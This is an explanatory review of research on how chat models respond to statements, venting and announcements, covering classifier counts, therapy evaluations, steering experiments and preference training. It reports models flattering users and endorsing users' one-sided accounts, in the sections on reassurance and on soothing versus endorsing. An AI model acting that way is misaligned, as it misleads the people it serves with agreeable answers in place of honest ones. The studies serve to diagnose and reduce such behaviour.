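The classifier can make mistakes in both directions. Its full instructions, which OpenAI has published, have no "unclear" option for a message that could be either a request or a remark. The definition of "doing" includes the sentence "User is drafting an email, writing code, etc." A user who writes "I'm drafting an email to my landlord" fits that description, even if they are only explaining why they'll be slow to answer. Conversely, someone who pastes in a paragraph and says "this sounds clumsy" probably wants it fixed, but a literal reader could label the message "expressing."

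Chatterji and colleagues checked the classifier against human judgements of messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They acknowledge that users' intentions can't be observed, so the labels are at best a careful person's guesses. Those guesses may well be wrong for an announcement that could pass for a request.

They also used a model to look for signs of satisfaction in each user's next message. Replies to asking messages did substantially better than replies to doing or expressing messages. Among topics, however, self-expression (chitchat, personal reflection and games) had the best ratio, with more than seven good exchanges for every bad one. Models may do well when the whole conversation is social and worse when a user in the middle of a task says something that isn't a request. But a message like "that's not what I meant" may also count as expressing, and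 users who are already annoyed would lower the score for expressing messages whatever the model replied.

OpenAI still uses the three labels. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 and excludes company accounts and Codex, its coding agent. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), doing is more than twice as common at work as elsewhere, while asking is still the largest category outside work. The balance may well have changed since mid-2025, so 13.8% is best read as a figure for that summer.

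### Why the two counts differ

Šekrst and Karlić found that 1.6% of messages in 2025 asked for nothing, while OpenAI found 13.8%. The difference in categories alone could produce such a gap. A message that is neither a social nicety nor an obvious request tends to be classified as "directive" under Šekrst and Karlić's scheme and as "expressing" under OpenAI's. "I'm going to rewrite this chapter tonight" would therefore count as a request in the first study and a non-request in the second.

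The samples also differ. The linguists used English prompts from conversations that people chose to publish. OpenAI sampled at random from users worldwide, most of whom never expected anyone else to see what they typed. It excluded deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training. These may include some of the most personal chats, in which case OpenAI's figure for expressing could be somewhat low.

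Anyone could easily test which difference matters more by running OpenAI's published instructions on the labelled prompts that Šekrst and Karlić have posted online. If about 14% of the 2025 prompts were classified as expressing, the difference in categories would explain the gap, while a result near 2% would suggest that the difference in samples does.

### What people say when they want nothing done

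*Taxonomy of User Needs and Actions* (Shelby, Diaz and Prabhakaran, 2025) is the best source on what these messages are like, which neither count shows. It sorts what users did in 1,193 public chatbot conversations into 57 types. In several of these types, the user asks for nothing. The examples below come from the paper, and the last column adds a suitable reply to each.

| Type of message | Example | A suitable reply |
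|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | "Okay, got it." | A word or two |
| Emotional reaction to the model's answer | "That's a scary thought." | A brief response in kind |
| Background information | "I'm a teacher planning a lesson." | A sign that the model will bear it in mind |
| Signal about what comes next | "I'll be right back." | "Take your time." |
| Talk not meant for the model | "Okay, so where did I put that file" | Very little |

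"I'll be right back" announces a small intention. Larger plans have no type of their own here either, and would mostly count as background information. One user in the collection, who regretted their degree and was thinking of quitting work to retake the college entrance examination, wrote "I want to study medicine again" and asked in the same message which universities to consider. Shelby and colleagues labelled the statement background information and the question a request.

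People probably announce plans more often than OpenAI's share of "expressing" messages suggests, because many announcements come with a question, and a scheme with one label per message would count the whole message as "asking". These cases are fairly safe, since the question shows what sort of help the user wants. Problems arise when the user sends only the announcement.

In another conversation, a user typed "Hello" and the model asked how it could assist. The user answered "no need to assist me" and asked whether they could just chat. They had no topic in mind, and the conversation went on for 41 user messages. The model's opening offer did no harm, but it shows that a model's default is to treat the user as someone who wants help.

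Shelby and colleagues don't report how often each of their 57 types occurs, and they call all of them "request types", even those in which the user requests nothing. But they observe that when people use a model for social or emotional purposes, background information can make up the vast majority of what they write. The share of requests therefore varies widely between conversations, and an average over all of ChatGPT is a poor guide to a chat in which someone has so far only described their week.

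### How much a cue should change the guess

The average is still where a model has to start when it knows nothing else. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. Suppose 1,000 users each send a statement that could be either a request or an announcement, and 900 of them are making requests. (The 2025 corpus would have roughly this ratio if about 20 of its 195 statements were really announcements.)

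Now add a cue. The word "tonight" in "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight" sets a time for the user's own work, so it suggests an announcement. Say that such a cue appears in 10% of requests and 50% of announcements, which makes it five times likelier in an announcement. It will then turn up in 90 requests and 50 announcements. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

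P(request | cue) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.64.

Suppose requests outnumber announcements nine to one, and a cue is *k* times more likely to appear in an announcement than in a request. A message with that cue is a request with probability 9/(9 + *k*), which is 64% when *k* is 5 and 31% when *k* is 20. An announcement is the better guess only when *k* is above nine.

To be right as often as possible, a model should therefore ignore the weaker cue. If it treats all 1,000 statements as requests, it makes 100 mistakes, one for each announcement. If it instead treats every message with the cue as an announcement, it gets 50 of the announcements right but misreads 90 requests. Together with the 50 announcements it still misses, that makes 140 mistakes.

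So a model that assumes users want help can be right about most messages and still get the same kind of message wrong every time. These errors also affect the same people repeatedly. A novelist who uses the chat each evening to say what they plan to write will keep getting unwanted advice, while someone who sends only requests will never notice a problem. A developer who looks at overall accuracy will see 90%, which doesn't show that the errors are concentrated among certain users.

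This argument works only if all mistakes are equally bad, and they aren't. A probability of 64% is enough to justify a one-line offer of help, but it is below the 75% threshold in the earlier example of an unwanted rewrite. Base rates are therefore a decent excuse for offering help too often, but a much weaker one for sending finished chapters that users may not want.

Models can also do better by combining cues. If two independent cues are each five times more likely in an announcement than in a request, together they are twenty-five times more likely, which lowers the probability of a request to 26%. A writer who says "tonight" and hasn't pasted in a chapter has given two such cues. Real cues overlap, so the true effect would be smaller, but a model that weighs the whole conversation can still revise its initial estimate.

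One natural sign of an announcement is that the message names nothing for the model to do. This sign becomes less informative as users trust models more to fill in missing requests. In Šekrst and Karlić's corpus, 37.1% of task requests lacked a stated task in 2023, and 52.0% did in 2025. Even if every announcement lacks one, this feature was about 2.7 times as likely in an announcement as in a task request in 2023, and about 1.9 times as likely in 2025.

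Researchers could test the base-rate explanation. If models over-help because requests are so common, their mistakes should cluster in ambiguous messages and disappear as users signal more clearly that they don't want help. "No need to assist me" is a very clear signal, and the model in Shelby and colleagues' example responded by dropping its offer and chatting. If a model kept offering help after that, the behavior would need a different explanation, such as training on human preferences that rewards help whether or not anyone asked for it.

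## Statements of feeling answered with solutions or reassurance

Suppose a user tells a chat model, "My sister skipped my book launch and I've been furious all day." In Searle's terms, this is mainly an expressive. The user is expressing anger and hasn't asked for help. If the next sentence were "How do I bring it up with her?", the message would also contain a directive, and suggestions would be the right reply. Many people would offer suggestions in both cases, and so do some models. Models also make the opposite mistake and comfort a user who wanted a straight answer.

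### Why venting is not a request for advice

Psychologists distinguish venting from advice-seeking by what the speaker hopes to get. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) draws on this research to study emotional support from language models. People who vent talk in an open-ended way and want emotional release and acknowledgement, while people who ask for advice are more composed, look ahead and want a solution. The contrast owes much to Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman, who in 1984 separated coping aimed at a problem from coping aimed at the feelings it causes.

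How people feel after venting depends partly on the response they get, so the wrong reply can keep venting from helping. A quick solution may suggest that the problem was simple or that the listener wants to move on.

Venting and seeking advice also differ in wording. Chi and colleagues collected 178,858 posts by 14,040 people who had written in both venting and advice communities on Reddit. When venting, people used more all-or-nothing language and more words for distress. When seeking advice, the same people wrote more tentatively and used more words about thinking. Because the study compared each person's posts with their own, the differences can't simply reflect gloomier people choosing to vent. They are averages, however, and many individual posts won't fit them.

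A listener who isn't sure whether someone wants solutions can ask. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) includes advice on telling "listening" from "fixing". In one of its examples, a listener suggests yoga to someone who has no energy left. The recommended alternative is to acknowledge how discouraging this must be, then ask whether the person wants some ideas or just a listener.

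### Problem-solving by early models

*A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (Chiu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) is an early measurement of the problem in therapy. It compares models with human therapists using a system called BOLT. The researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 to act as professional therapists. The models wrote single replies within real therapy transcripts and also held whole conversations with simulated clients. A classifier then labelled the therapist's behaviour in each turn, using 13 categories such as problem-solving, reflecting the client's emotions and asking about experiences.

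The human comparison came from 259 conversations, already labeled as high or low quality, in motivational interviewing, a style of therapy that helps clients find their own reasons to change. Therapists in the high-quality conversations did less problem-solving and asked more about the client's experiences and feelings. They were also more likely to reflect a negative emotion back when a client shared one.

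When clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4 offered problem-solving 18.1% more often than human therapists did in average-quality therapy, GPT-3.5 16.6% more often and the larger Llama 2 14.2% more often (the figures appear to be differences in percentage points). Across all turns, the gaps were wider, at 31.9%, 23.1% and 19.9%. This suggests that the models tended to offer solutions in general, including when clients talked about feelings.

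All four models reflected clients' emotions somewhat more often than the average human therapist did. They seem to have acknowledged the feeling and then added a solution, so a test that measured only empathy would have missed the problem.

Chiu and colleagues also prompted the models to do less problem-solving. GPT-4's problem-solving rate fell from 47.6% to 26.5%, while GPT-3.5's barely changed, from 40.1% to 39.2%. GPT-4 could evidently hold back solutions when instructed to, but the instruction applied to every client, so the test doesn't show whether it could tell which clients wanted solutions.

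All four models are now several generations old, so these results are historical. The study also did not test misread intent alone, because a client in therapy has usually come for help with something, and another school of therapy might call for more suggestions than motivational interviewing does. The classifier was fairly inaccurate, scoring 57.7 out of 100 on a measure that gives each therapist behaviour equal weight. Chiu and colleagues suspected that RLHF had taught the models to offer solutions, but did not test this.

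### Therapists' complaints about newer models

Mental-health experts have made much the same complaint about models from 2026. In *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?*, Lee, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied ruptures, moments when a therapist and client's relationship becomes strained. A client might complain that the sessions aren't helping, or start giving one-word answers.

The researchers adapted material from a manual for human therapists into 21 short chats between a client and a chatbot, each containing at least one rupture. For each chat, ChatGPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3, all in their "thinking" modes, identified the type of rupture, chose one of the manual's ten repair strategies and wrote the chatbot's next message. Then 22 experts, from doctoral students to experienced clinicians, each rated the models' messages for seven of the chats.

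The experts most often objected that the models moved too quickly from acknowledging the strain to offering solutions. This gave a client who had just voiced a frustration little chance to say more about it. The experts said they would usually validate the feeling first, then ask an open question, and change the plan later with the client's help. Gemini's most common strategy was to change the tasks or goals of the therapy, which it used in 11 of the 21 chats.

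Some experts also complained that the models stated what the client was feeling instead of asking. One objected that the replies assumed the client was in a lot of pain. Such validation can go wrong in the same way as advice, because the model responds to something the client hasn't said.

The average rating was 2.99 out of 5, with no reliable overall difference between the three models. Several experts thought the messages were a decent start, and better than they had expected from AI. But the experts rated no human replies, so the score can't show how much better a therapist would have done. The format probably also encouraged early solutions, because each model had to pick one strategy and write one message, whereas the experts could describe a sequence of steps.

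The models named the ruptures much better than they repaired them. All three matched the manual's broad category in every chat, while the experts did so 73.4% of the time. The models' prompts included the manual's definitions, and the chats contained fairly explicit cues, so these results don't clearly show a response failure, in which a model identifies the trouble but still replies poorly. The experts' lower score partly reflects real ambiguity, because a short answer can signal withdrawal or just be how that client writes.

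A model can label a message correctly and still fail to recognise what the client meant, so the labels don't prove recognition. For example, it may correctly label a message "complaint about progress" without knowing whether the client wants a new plan, an apology or a chance to explain, and then guess wrongly.

### When the user has ruled out advice

If the base-rate explanation of unrequested help is right, models should stop offering it once users clearly say they don't want it. Ariel and Laban tested something close to this with 35 messages in which the user asks only for empathy. In one, a colleague has taken credit for the user's idea in front of the whole team, and the user writes, "I don't want advice, I just need someone to hear me."

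Raters scored each reply by imagining it without the problem-solving and judging whether enough emotional support was left. Another 65 messages came from distressed users who also faced a hard practical constraint. For these, raters imagined the reply without the comfort and judged whether a useful answer was left. One such user, newly diagnosed with type 1 diabetes, is scared and has no insurance to pay for insulin. A reply fails if it validates the fear and mentions "programs" without naming one.

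| Model | Solved problems when the user wanted empathy | Gave comfort in place of practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.3% | 53.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.9% | 20.0% |

Across the seven strongest models, including two not in the table, the rate of giving practical help to people who wanted comfort was 8.2%, and the rate of comforting people who needed practical help was 0.9%. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, often made both mistakes, so a tendency toward one doesn't rule out the other.

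Each model received only 35 messages, so GPT-5.4's 5.7% failure rate is two replies. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, two of the older models in the group, produced 13 of the group's 20 failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 together failed on 7 of 105 messages. The base-rate explanation fits these newer models quite well, because a clear signal stopped most of their unrequested problem-solving. It fits Mistral 7B much less well, because that model kept solving problems in about four cases out of ten.

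These rates probably understate how often the models gave *any* advice. A reply counted as a failure only if problem-solving made up about half of it or more, so a single tip after three sympathetic sentences would normally have passed. The messages were also easier to interpret than most real venting, since angry people seldom say that they are venting. A model could do well on this test and still give the furious writer a plan for confronting the sister.

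Ariel and Laban think the problem is that models don't recognise when warmth is the goal. But they scored only the replies, which can't show whether a model missed the goal or recognised it and still replied badly. When a user has written "I don't want advice", the second explanation seems at least as likely, especially for a large model that follows much subtler instructions.

People don't always mind getting advice along with sympathy. *Empathy on Demand* (2026) reports two studies of support for people facing verbal harassment. Replies from general-purpose models were more action-oriented than those from trained professionals or untrained people, and contained more validation and more signs of taking the other person's perspective. Recipients felt more heard and more confident that they could cope. These results mean that a suggestion made after a statement of feeling isn't always an error.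 They don't show that people who only want to vent welcome suggestions, because someone facing harassment may well want to know what to do.

### Soothing a feeling and endorsing a story

Chi and colleagues then tested whether a current model treats venting differently from advice-seeking without being told which is which. They took 2,991 posts, split between the venting and advice communities, excluding any that contained words such as "venting" or "advice". GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answered every post three times, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend, and once as a licensed therapist.

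Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then scored each response for nine behaviours. These fell into three groups.

| Group | Behaviours | Share of responses containing each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Treating the feelings as understandable; calming acute distress; affirming the person's worth or competence | 80–93% |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining the reaction or calling it normal; gently questioning the user's moral view | 68–85% |
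| Endorse | Agreeing with the user's view of other people; agreeing with the user's account of the causes; intensifying the emotion | 19–40% |

Venting posts drew more soothing from the model, by 0.58 standard deviations (a moderate difference), and more endorsement, by 0.31 (a small one). Adjusting for the posts' length, topic, negative feeling and conflict with other people reduced the difference in endorsement to 0.23, so the model was responding to more than how upset the poster sounded.

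None of the nine behaviours is advice-giving. A response that comforts the writer for three sentences and stops could get the same score for soothing as one that also adds a five-step plan for confronting the sister, and none of the nine scores would reflect the plan. The study is good evidence that GPT-5.6 adapts to the act, but it doesn't test for unrequested advice. Scoring the same responses for advice-giving as a tenth behaviour would fill the gap with fairly little extra work.

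The community where a post appeared is also an imperfect indicator of what the poster wanted. Some people ask for help in venting communities, and all the posters were writing to other people rather than to a chatbot. Unlike the earlier comparison of wording, this one was mostly between different authors. Chi and colleagues therefore treat the differences between venting and advice-seeking as associations.

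The rise in endorsement is more worrying than the rise in soothing, because most vents contain claims as well as feelings. Someone who writes "My sister skipped my launch to humiliate me" is expressing anger and also making a claim about the sister's motives. A model can respond to the anger by saying how much that must have hurt. But if it agrees that the sister wanted to humiliate the writer, it accepts a claim about someone it has never heard from. It can do this even when it correctly recognises that the writer is venting.

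A model can comfort users more without agreeing with them more. When told to play a therapist, models wrote responses with more soothing (by 0.48 standard deviations) and more reframing (0.22) than under no special instructions, but slightly less endorsement (by 0.10). Responses written in the role of a friend also contained more soothing (0.35), but they contained more endorsement (0.21) and a little less reframing. The gap in endorsement between the two roles was wider for venting posts than for advice posts, so a user who asks a model to be a supportive friend may get more agreement just when their account of events is most one-sided.

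People without clinical training often don't notice the difference. When 94 of them assessed a sample of the responses, their majority votes caught only 60% of the instances of endorsement that two clinically trained raters had both marked. They also rated the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful. The trained raters often disagreed with each other about endorsement too, so even specialists find it hard to judge. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreement isn't always a fault, because sometimes the sister did behave badly. They measured only the responses, so their study doesn't show whether endorsement made anyone feel worse.

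### Reassurance for someone who wanted an answer

A user who asks "Was I wrong to stop speaking to her?" may want an honest verdict, but models often respond with sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. Cheng and colleagues propose that models do this because they assume the user wants reassurance. The researchers used two methods to get models to state such assumptions.

In the open-ended method, the researchers asked a model for its three most likely descriptions of the user and the probability of each. One message came from someone who felt left out because a friend hadn't invited them to her wedding. Llama-70B gave 0.5 to a user who was hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 to one who wanted an explanation, and 0.2 to one who was angry and wanted empathy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the phrase "seeking validation" in more than a quarter of their answers about posts from an online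 forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong.

In the structured method, a model scores nine fixed assumptions from 0 to 1, including that the user wants emotional support, information, practical help or objectivity, or that the user is right. Scores are easier to compare than descriptions, and researchers can use them to study what happens inside a model. The scores agreed only moderately with human judgements of the same messages. Given one message that people had scored high on an assumption and one they had scored low, the largest models would rank the two correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

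Having a model state its assumptions before it replies is an easy fix to try, but it can make the replies more sycophantic. If the model's guess about the user is wrong, writing it down may make the model more likely to stick to it.

Whether the guess is wrong depends partly on who the user thinks they are talking to. Cheng and colleagues showed people identical questions, addressed either to another person or to an AI, and had them choose between information, reassurance and emotional support. For questions that hinted at a wish for reassurance, 94% chose reassurance or emotional support when the question was for a person, compared with 58% when it was for an AI. For the posts about being in the wrong, the figures were 68% and 54%. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models learn what people want from conversations between people and don't adjust for users expecting more objective answers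 from an AI.

The two groups answered different questions, which weakens the comparison. One judged what the asker was *seeking* from another person, while the other said what they would *expect* from an AI, and someone can want comfort from a machine without expecting to get it. In a separate task, people inferred the author's intent in both situations, and the results also showed a greater expectation of information and practical help from AI. The gap is therefore probably real, though its size is less certain. When the question was for an AI, more than half of the answers still favoured comfort. On these questions, a model that assumes users want reassurance would be right slightly more often than not, but it would fail more than 40% of the time because those users wanted facts.

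### Changing the assumption inside the model

What a model writes about a user may have little to do with how it produces its replies. To find out whether the assumptions affect the replies, Cheng and colleagues worked inside two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They ran a message through the model and recorded its internal activations, the long list of numbers that a layer of the model computes from the text. Call the list *h*.
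2. They trained a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts an assumption score from those numbers. It gives each number a weight and adds up the results: score ≈ *v* · *h* + *b*, where *v* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. The scores to be predicted came from models' own answers under the structured method.
3. They tested the probe on messages it had not seen. The probes for emotional support worked best, accounting for about 91% of the variation in scores when applied to the larger model.
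4. While the model was writing a reply, they added a multiple of the weights to its activations: *h*(steered) = *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the assumption and a negative one weakens it.

The fourth step, called steering, tests whether the model uses the pattern found by the probe to produce its reply. Adding *v* should change the reply if the model does use the pattern, and should have no particular effect if the pattern only accompanies the assumption.

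Strengthening the models' assumption that the user wanted emotional support or validation made them validate and hedge more. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help made them validate less. The quality of the replies, as scored by a reward model, fell by at most about 10% over the range tested. Steering against sycophancy directly, rather than through these assumptions, could reduce the scores by more than half.

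These results suggest that models give unwanted reassurance partly because they fail to recognize what the user wants. If the models had recognized that the user wanted facts and flattered them anyway, changing the assumption should have made little difference.

Other results fit response failure better. Sycophantic models also tend to accept a user's doubtful premises, and strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information reduced this only slightly. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity made the models hedge more, which Cheng and colleagues did not expect. The models may have correctly inferred that the user wanted an objective verdict but responded with a vague one. Steering also had weak effects on factual errors and on false beliefs about cancer, perhaps because a model can't correct a mistake if it lacks the right answer.

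The evidence for recognition failure is not conclusive. The pattern for "wants emotional support" may include a generally warm tone, in which case adding it to the activations would make replies warmer whatever the model assumed about the user. The experiments also relied on two fairly old open models. Nobody asked the people who wrote the messages what they had wanted, so some of the assumptions that led to reassurance may have been correct.

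Steering every conversation by the same amount would be a poor fix. Steering towards information would help the user who wants a verdict, but it would give the user who is furious with a sister a brisk assessment of the family. Cheng and colleagues accept that a uniform shift is often undesirable. A useful correction has to depend on the message, so it still requires working out what the user meant.

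### A question that comes with a disclosure

A message can also combine an ordinary factual question with a sign of serious distress. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses*, found that chatbots sometimes answered the literal question and missed the distress. Some of the chatbots were marketed for therapy. Human therapists did significantly better on the same messages.

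In some of these replies, the model expressed sympathy and then answered the question as if the two parts of the message were unrelated. Responding to each part separately works for the user who is about to resign, but it fails when the disclosure changes what the question means. A person in distress may need the model to ask how they are instead of answering the question, even though they did not request that.

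## Does training on human preferences encourage unrequested help?

Requests are so common that a model could give unrequested help just by defaulting to the most likely interpretation of a message. This is the base-rate explanation. Several research teams suspect that preference optimization also teaches chat models to answer at once when they should ask a question or simply acknowledge what the user said.

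The evidence partly supports the idea that training on human preferences encourages unrequested help. In the models studied, this training made follow-up questions rarer and made models worse at asking questions and acknowledging what was said at the points where a person would. But none of the experiments measured replies to statements of intent, so it is still an inference that the training makes a model rewrite a chapter when the writer wanted to do it themselves.

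### The argument in four premises

1. Nearly all the messages in preference training are requests.
2. Raters judge one reply at a time and don't see what the user says next.
3. Raters prefer a substantive answer to a question or a brief acknowledgement.
4. Optimization amplifies that preference, so the trained model favours substantive answers more strongly than the raters did.

If all four hold, a model that receives "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight" will tend to reply with tips or a chapter, whatever the writer meant. It might do so even after the writer has clearly signaled that they don't want help, which the base-rate explanation can't account for.

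*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, by Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, argues for the second and third premises. A rater who sees one turn may find a wrong or rambling attempt at an answer more helpful than a question, because the question's benefit comes later. Raters may also like long replies more than users do, since a long reply covers several readings of a vague message and only the user has to search it for the relevant part. Herlihy and colleagues offer both points as conjecture and did not train any models to test them.

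The second premise matters more for clarifying questions than for acknowledgements. A clarifying question is useful only once the user answers it, but raters can judge the value of "Good luck with it tonight" without seeing another turn. If they undervalue the good wishes, it is more likely because they treat every message as a task or can't tell that the writer was looking forward to the work.

### Where each premise enters the objective

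In RLHF, the model writes replies to a set of training messages, and training adjusts it to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [ *π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*) ]

Here *x* is a message, *y* is the model's reply and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for that reply. The rest is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. It compares the reply's probability under the model in training, *π*, with its probability under the starting model, *π*₀, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also added a term for predicting ordinary text, which helped InstructGPT keep skills it was otherwise losing.

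The first premise is about *x*, the training messages. The average covers only these messages, so if hardly any of them announce a plan, bad replies to announcements barely lower the average. The second premise is about *r*, which depends only on the message and a single reply. InstructGPT's training ended each episode after that reply, with no term for the user's next message.

The third premise is about the values of *r*. Developers fit the reward model so that the difference between two replies' scores is the log odds that a rater would choose the first over the second. If 60% of raters would choose a page of tips over "Good luck with it tonight," the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the tips score higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41.

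The fourth premise comes from the maximizing. By a standard result, the model that does best on this objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by *e* to the power *r*/*β*, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. For our two replies, this gives

final odds of tips = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/*β*).

Suppose the starting model sends the two replies equally often. If *β* is 1, the trained model sends tips 60% of the time, the same rate at which raters prefer them. If *β* is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the model sends tips 98% of the time.

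Real training stops short of this optimum, and I chose both values of *β* only for illustration.

 

The amplification favors whichever response most raters chose. If 60% had chosen the good wishes, the same step would have almost eliminated the tips, so the argument depends heavily on the third premise. DPO is designed to reach the same optimum without a separate reward model, so this applies to it too.

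### What InstructGPT's raters saw

The InstructGPT paper describes its training messages and rating instructions in enough detail to check the first two premises, at least for 2022. About 88% of the prompts in the reward model's dataset were in categories that are requests almost by definition, such as generating text, answering questions, brainstorming and summarizing. Only "chat" (8.4%) and "other" (3.5%) could include many messages that ask for nothing, and they contain requests too. One sample chat, for example, ends with a customer who would like to cancel a subscription.

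Messages that asked for nothing therefore probably made up well under 12% of InstructGPT's training set. OpenAI later put their share of ChatGPT users' messages at 11% to 14%, so the training set probably under-represented them.

The rating instructions encourage unrequested help more than the prompt mix does. They tell raters that each input describes a task, which the user may have specified only indirectly. A rater who followed them would look for a task in "I want to rewrite this chapter tonight" and would probably find one. Raters were also told to skip inputs whose task was very unclear, which may have removed some of the messages from which the model would have learned to ask what the user wanted.

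The second premise holds for InstructGPT. Raters ranked four to nine replies to the same prompt, which could include earlier turns of a chat but nothing that came after the replies.

The instructions fit the third premise less well. They list asking for clarification as helpful when a user's instruction is too confusing, and they count overly long or rambling answers as a fault. For borderline cases, they ask raters to imagine which output they would rather get from a customer assistant trying to help with the task, which again favours help. However, these instructions come from the final evaluations, and OpenAI revised its instructions as the project went on. During training, raters put helpfulness to the user above everything else.

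The example replies that contractors wrote for the earlier fine-tuning stage were short. The median length was 39 tokens for replies to customers' prompts and 18 for replies to prompts the contractors wrote themselves. If InstructGPT gave people more than they wanted, it probably didn't learn to do so from those examples.

### How often models check before they answer

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) compares how often models and people in conversation use three grounding acts, which are moves that check or signal understanding. A clarifying question is about something the other person has said ("Do you mean the prologue?"), a follow-up question asks for further information ("When is it due?"), and an acknowledgement shows understanding ("I see").

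The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections, in which people gave emotional support, taught English or tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each of the supporter's, teacher's or persuader's turns, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message in that role, so that they could compare its message with the one the person had written. GPT-4 labelled the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' own fairly closely.

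| Setting | Follow-up questions (GPT-3.5 / people) | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 10.8% / 27.9% | 1.1% / 12.9% | 0% / 3.1% |
| Teaching | 11.6% / 12.0% | 5.7% / 16.6% | 0.6% / 3.8% |
| Persuasion | 1.7% / 8.2% | 1.8% / 6.1% | 0% / 0.3% |

The researchers calculated that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, though averaging the nine drops in the table gives about 73%. The gap varies a lot between settings. As a teacher, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions almost as often as the real teachers did, but as a supporter it asked fewer than half as many as people did.

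A message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. If GPT-3.5 said it understood how hard things were and then added suggestions, the message would not count. The low figures are therefore compatible with the earlier finding that models playing therapists reflected clients' feelings and then offered a solution.

In one of the emotional-support conversations, someone leaving for a new job was sad because their friends at work were upset. The human supporter said this could be awkward and asked whether they were happy about the new position. GPT-3.5 expressed understanding and said that communication is key. The researchers read 160 cases like this, in which a person used a grounding act and the model didn't. In 44% of the cases they could classify, the person had made an acknowledgement to show empathy.

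A model could also ask the right number of questions at the wrong moments. To check for this, Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. GPT-3.5 averaged about 11 for follow-up questions, 11 for acknowledgements and 0 for clarifying questions. Pairs of therapists and counsellors who wrote the next message for the same 50 contexts scored between 29 and 48, though the 48 is based on only four clarifying questions.

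### Before and after preference training

To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on example dialogues and saved ten versions during training. They then took the version that agreed most closely with people and trained it further with DPO on pairs of better and worse replies, saving ten more versions along the way. Each version wrote the supporter's messages in the emotional-support conversations.

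Fine-tuning on dialogues had no detectable effect on agreement with people. During DPO, agreement, measured by kappa, fell as training went on. Its correlation with the number of training steps was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifying questions, where −1 would mean a perfectly steady decline.

Correlations show how steadily agreement fell but not how far, so the next table gives the levels of agreement. It also includes levels for Llama 7B models that another team trained. PPO is the reinforcement learning method OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

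| Model | Follow-up questions (rate / kappa) | Acknowledgements (rate / kappa) | Clarifying questions (rate / kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% / 18.5 | 12.1% / 26.9 | 0.5% / 12.4 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0% / 15.3 | 19.1% / 19.3 | 0.9% / 9.8 |
| Llama, base model | 15.6% / 18.2 | 15.3% / 22.8 | 3.0% / 14.5 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% / 19.1 | 16.7% / 28.6 | 2.2% / 14.4 |
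| Llama, then DPO | 11.2% / 12.1 | 16.1% / 18.2 | 2.1% / 5.2 |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1% / 13.2 | 14.1% / 19.5 | 2.6% / 6.5 |

After DPO, Mistral acknowledged more often than before, and more often than the human supporters, who did so in 12.9% of messages. But its acknowledgements matched people's timing less well. Its follow-up questions became rarer, though grounding acts overall did not, since its three rates add up to 36.0%, compared with 32.6% before. The increase in acknowledgements fits poorly with the third premise, which implies that preference training should make brief acknowledgements rarer.

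Part of Mistral's fall in agreement may be due to chance. The researchers started DPO from the version with the highest kappa, and the best of ten scores is usually a slight overestimate. But that overestimate should disappear at the first new measurement, and it wouldn't produce a decline that continued through training.

The preferences in Mistral's DPO data were also synthetic: AI models had judged the replies. The experiment therefore tests preference optimization in general and gives only indirect evidence about human preferences. The Llama models allow a more direct test because their training used several collections of real human feedback. Compared with the fine-tuned version, kappa fell by an average of 39.0% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO. The rates fell much less, by 7.0% and 12.1%.

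The base Llama model, trained only to predict text, asked follow-up questions in 15.6% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for people. Preference training with DPO widened this gap, but about three quarters of the gap measured after DPO was there before any fine-tuning.

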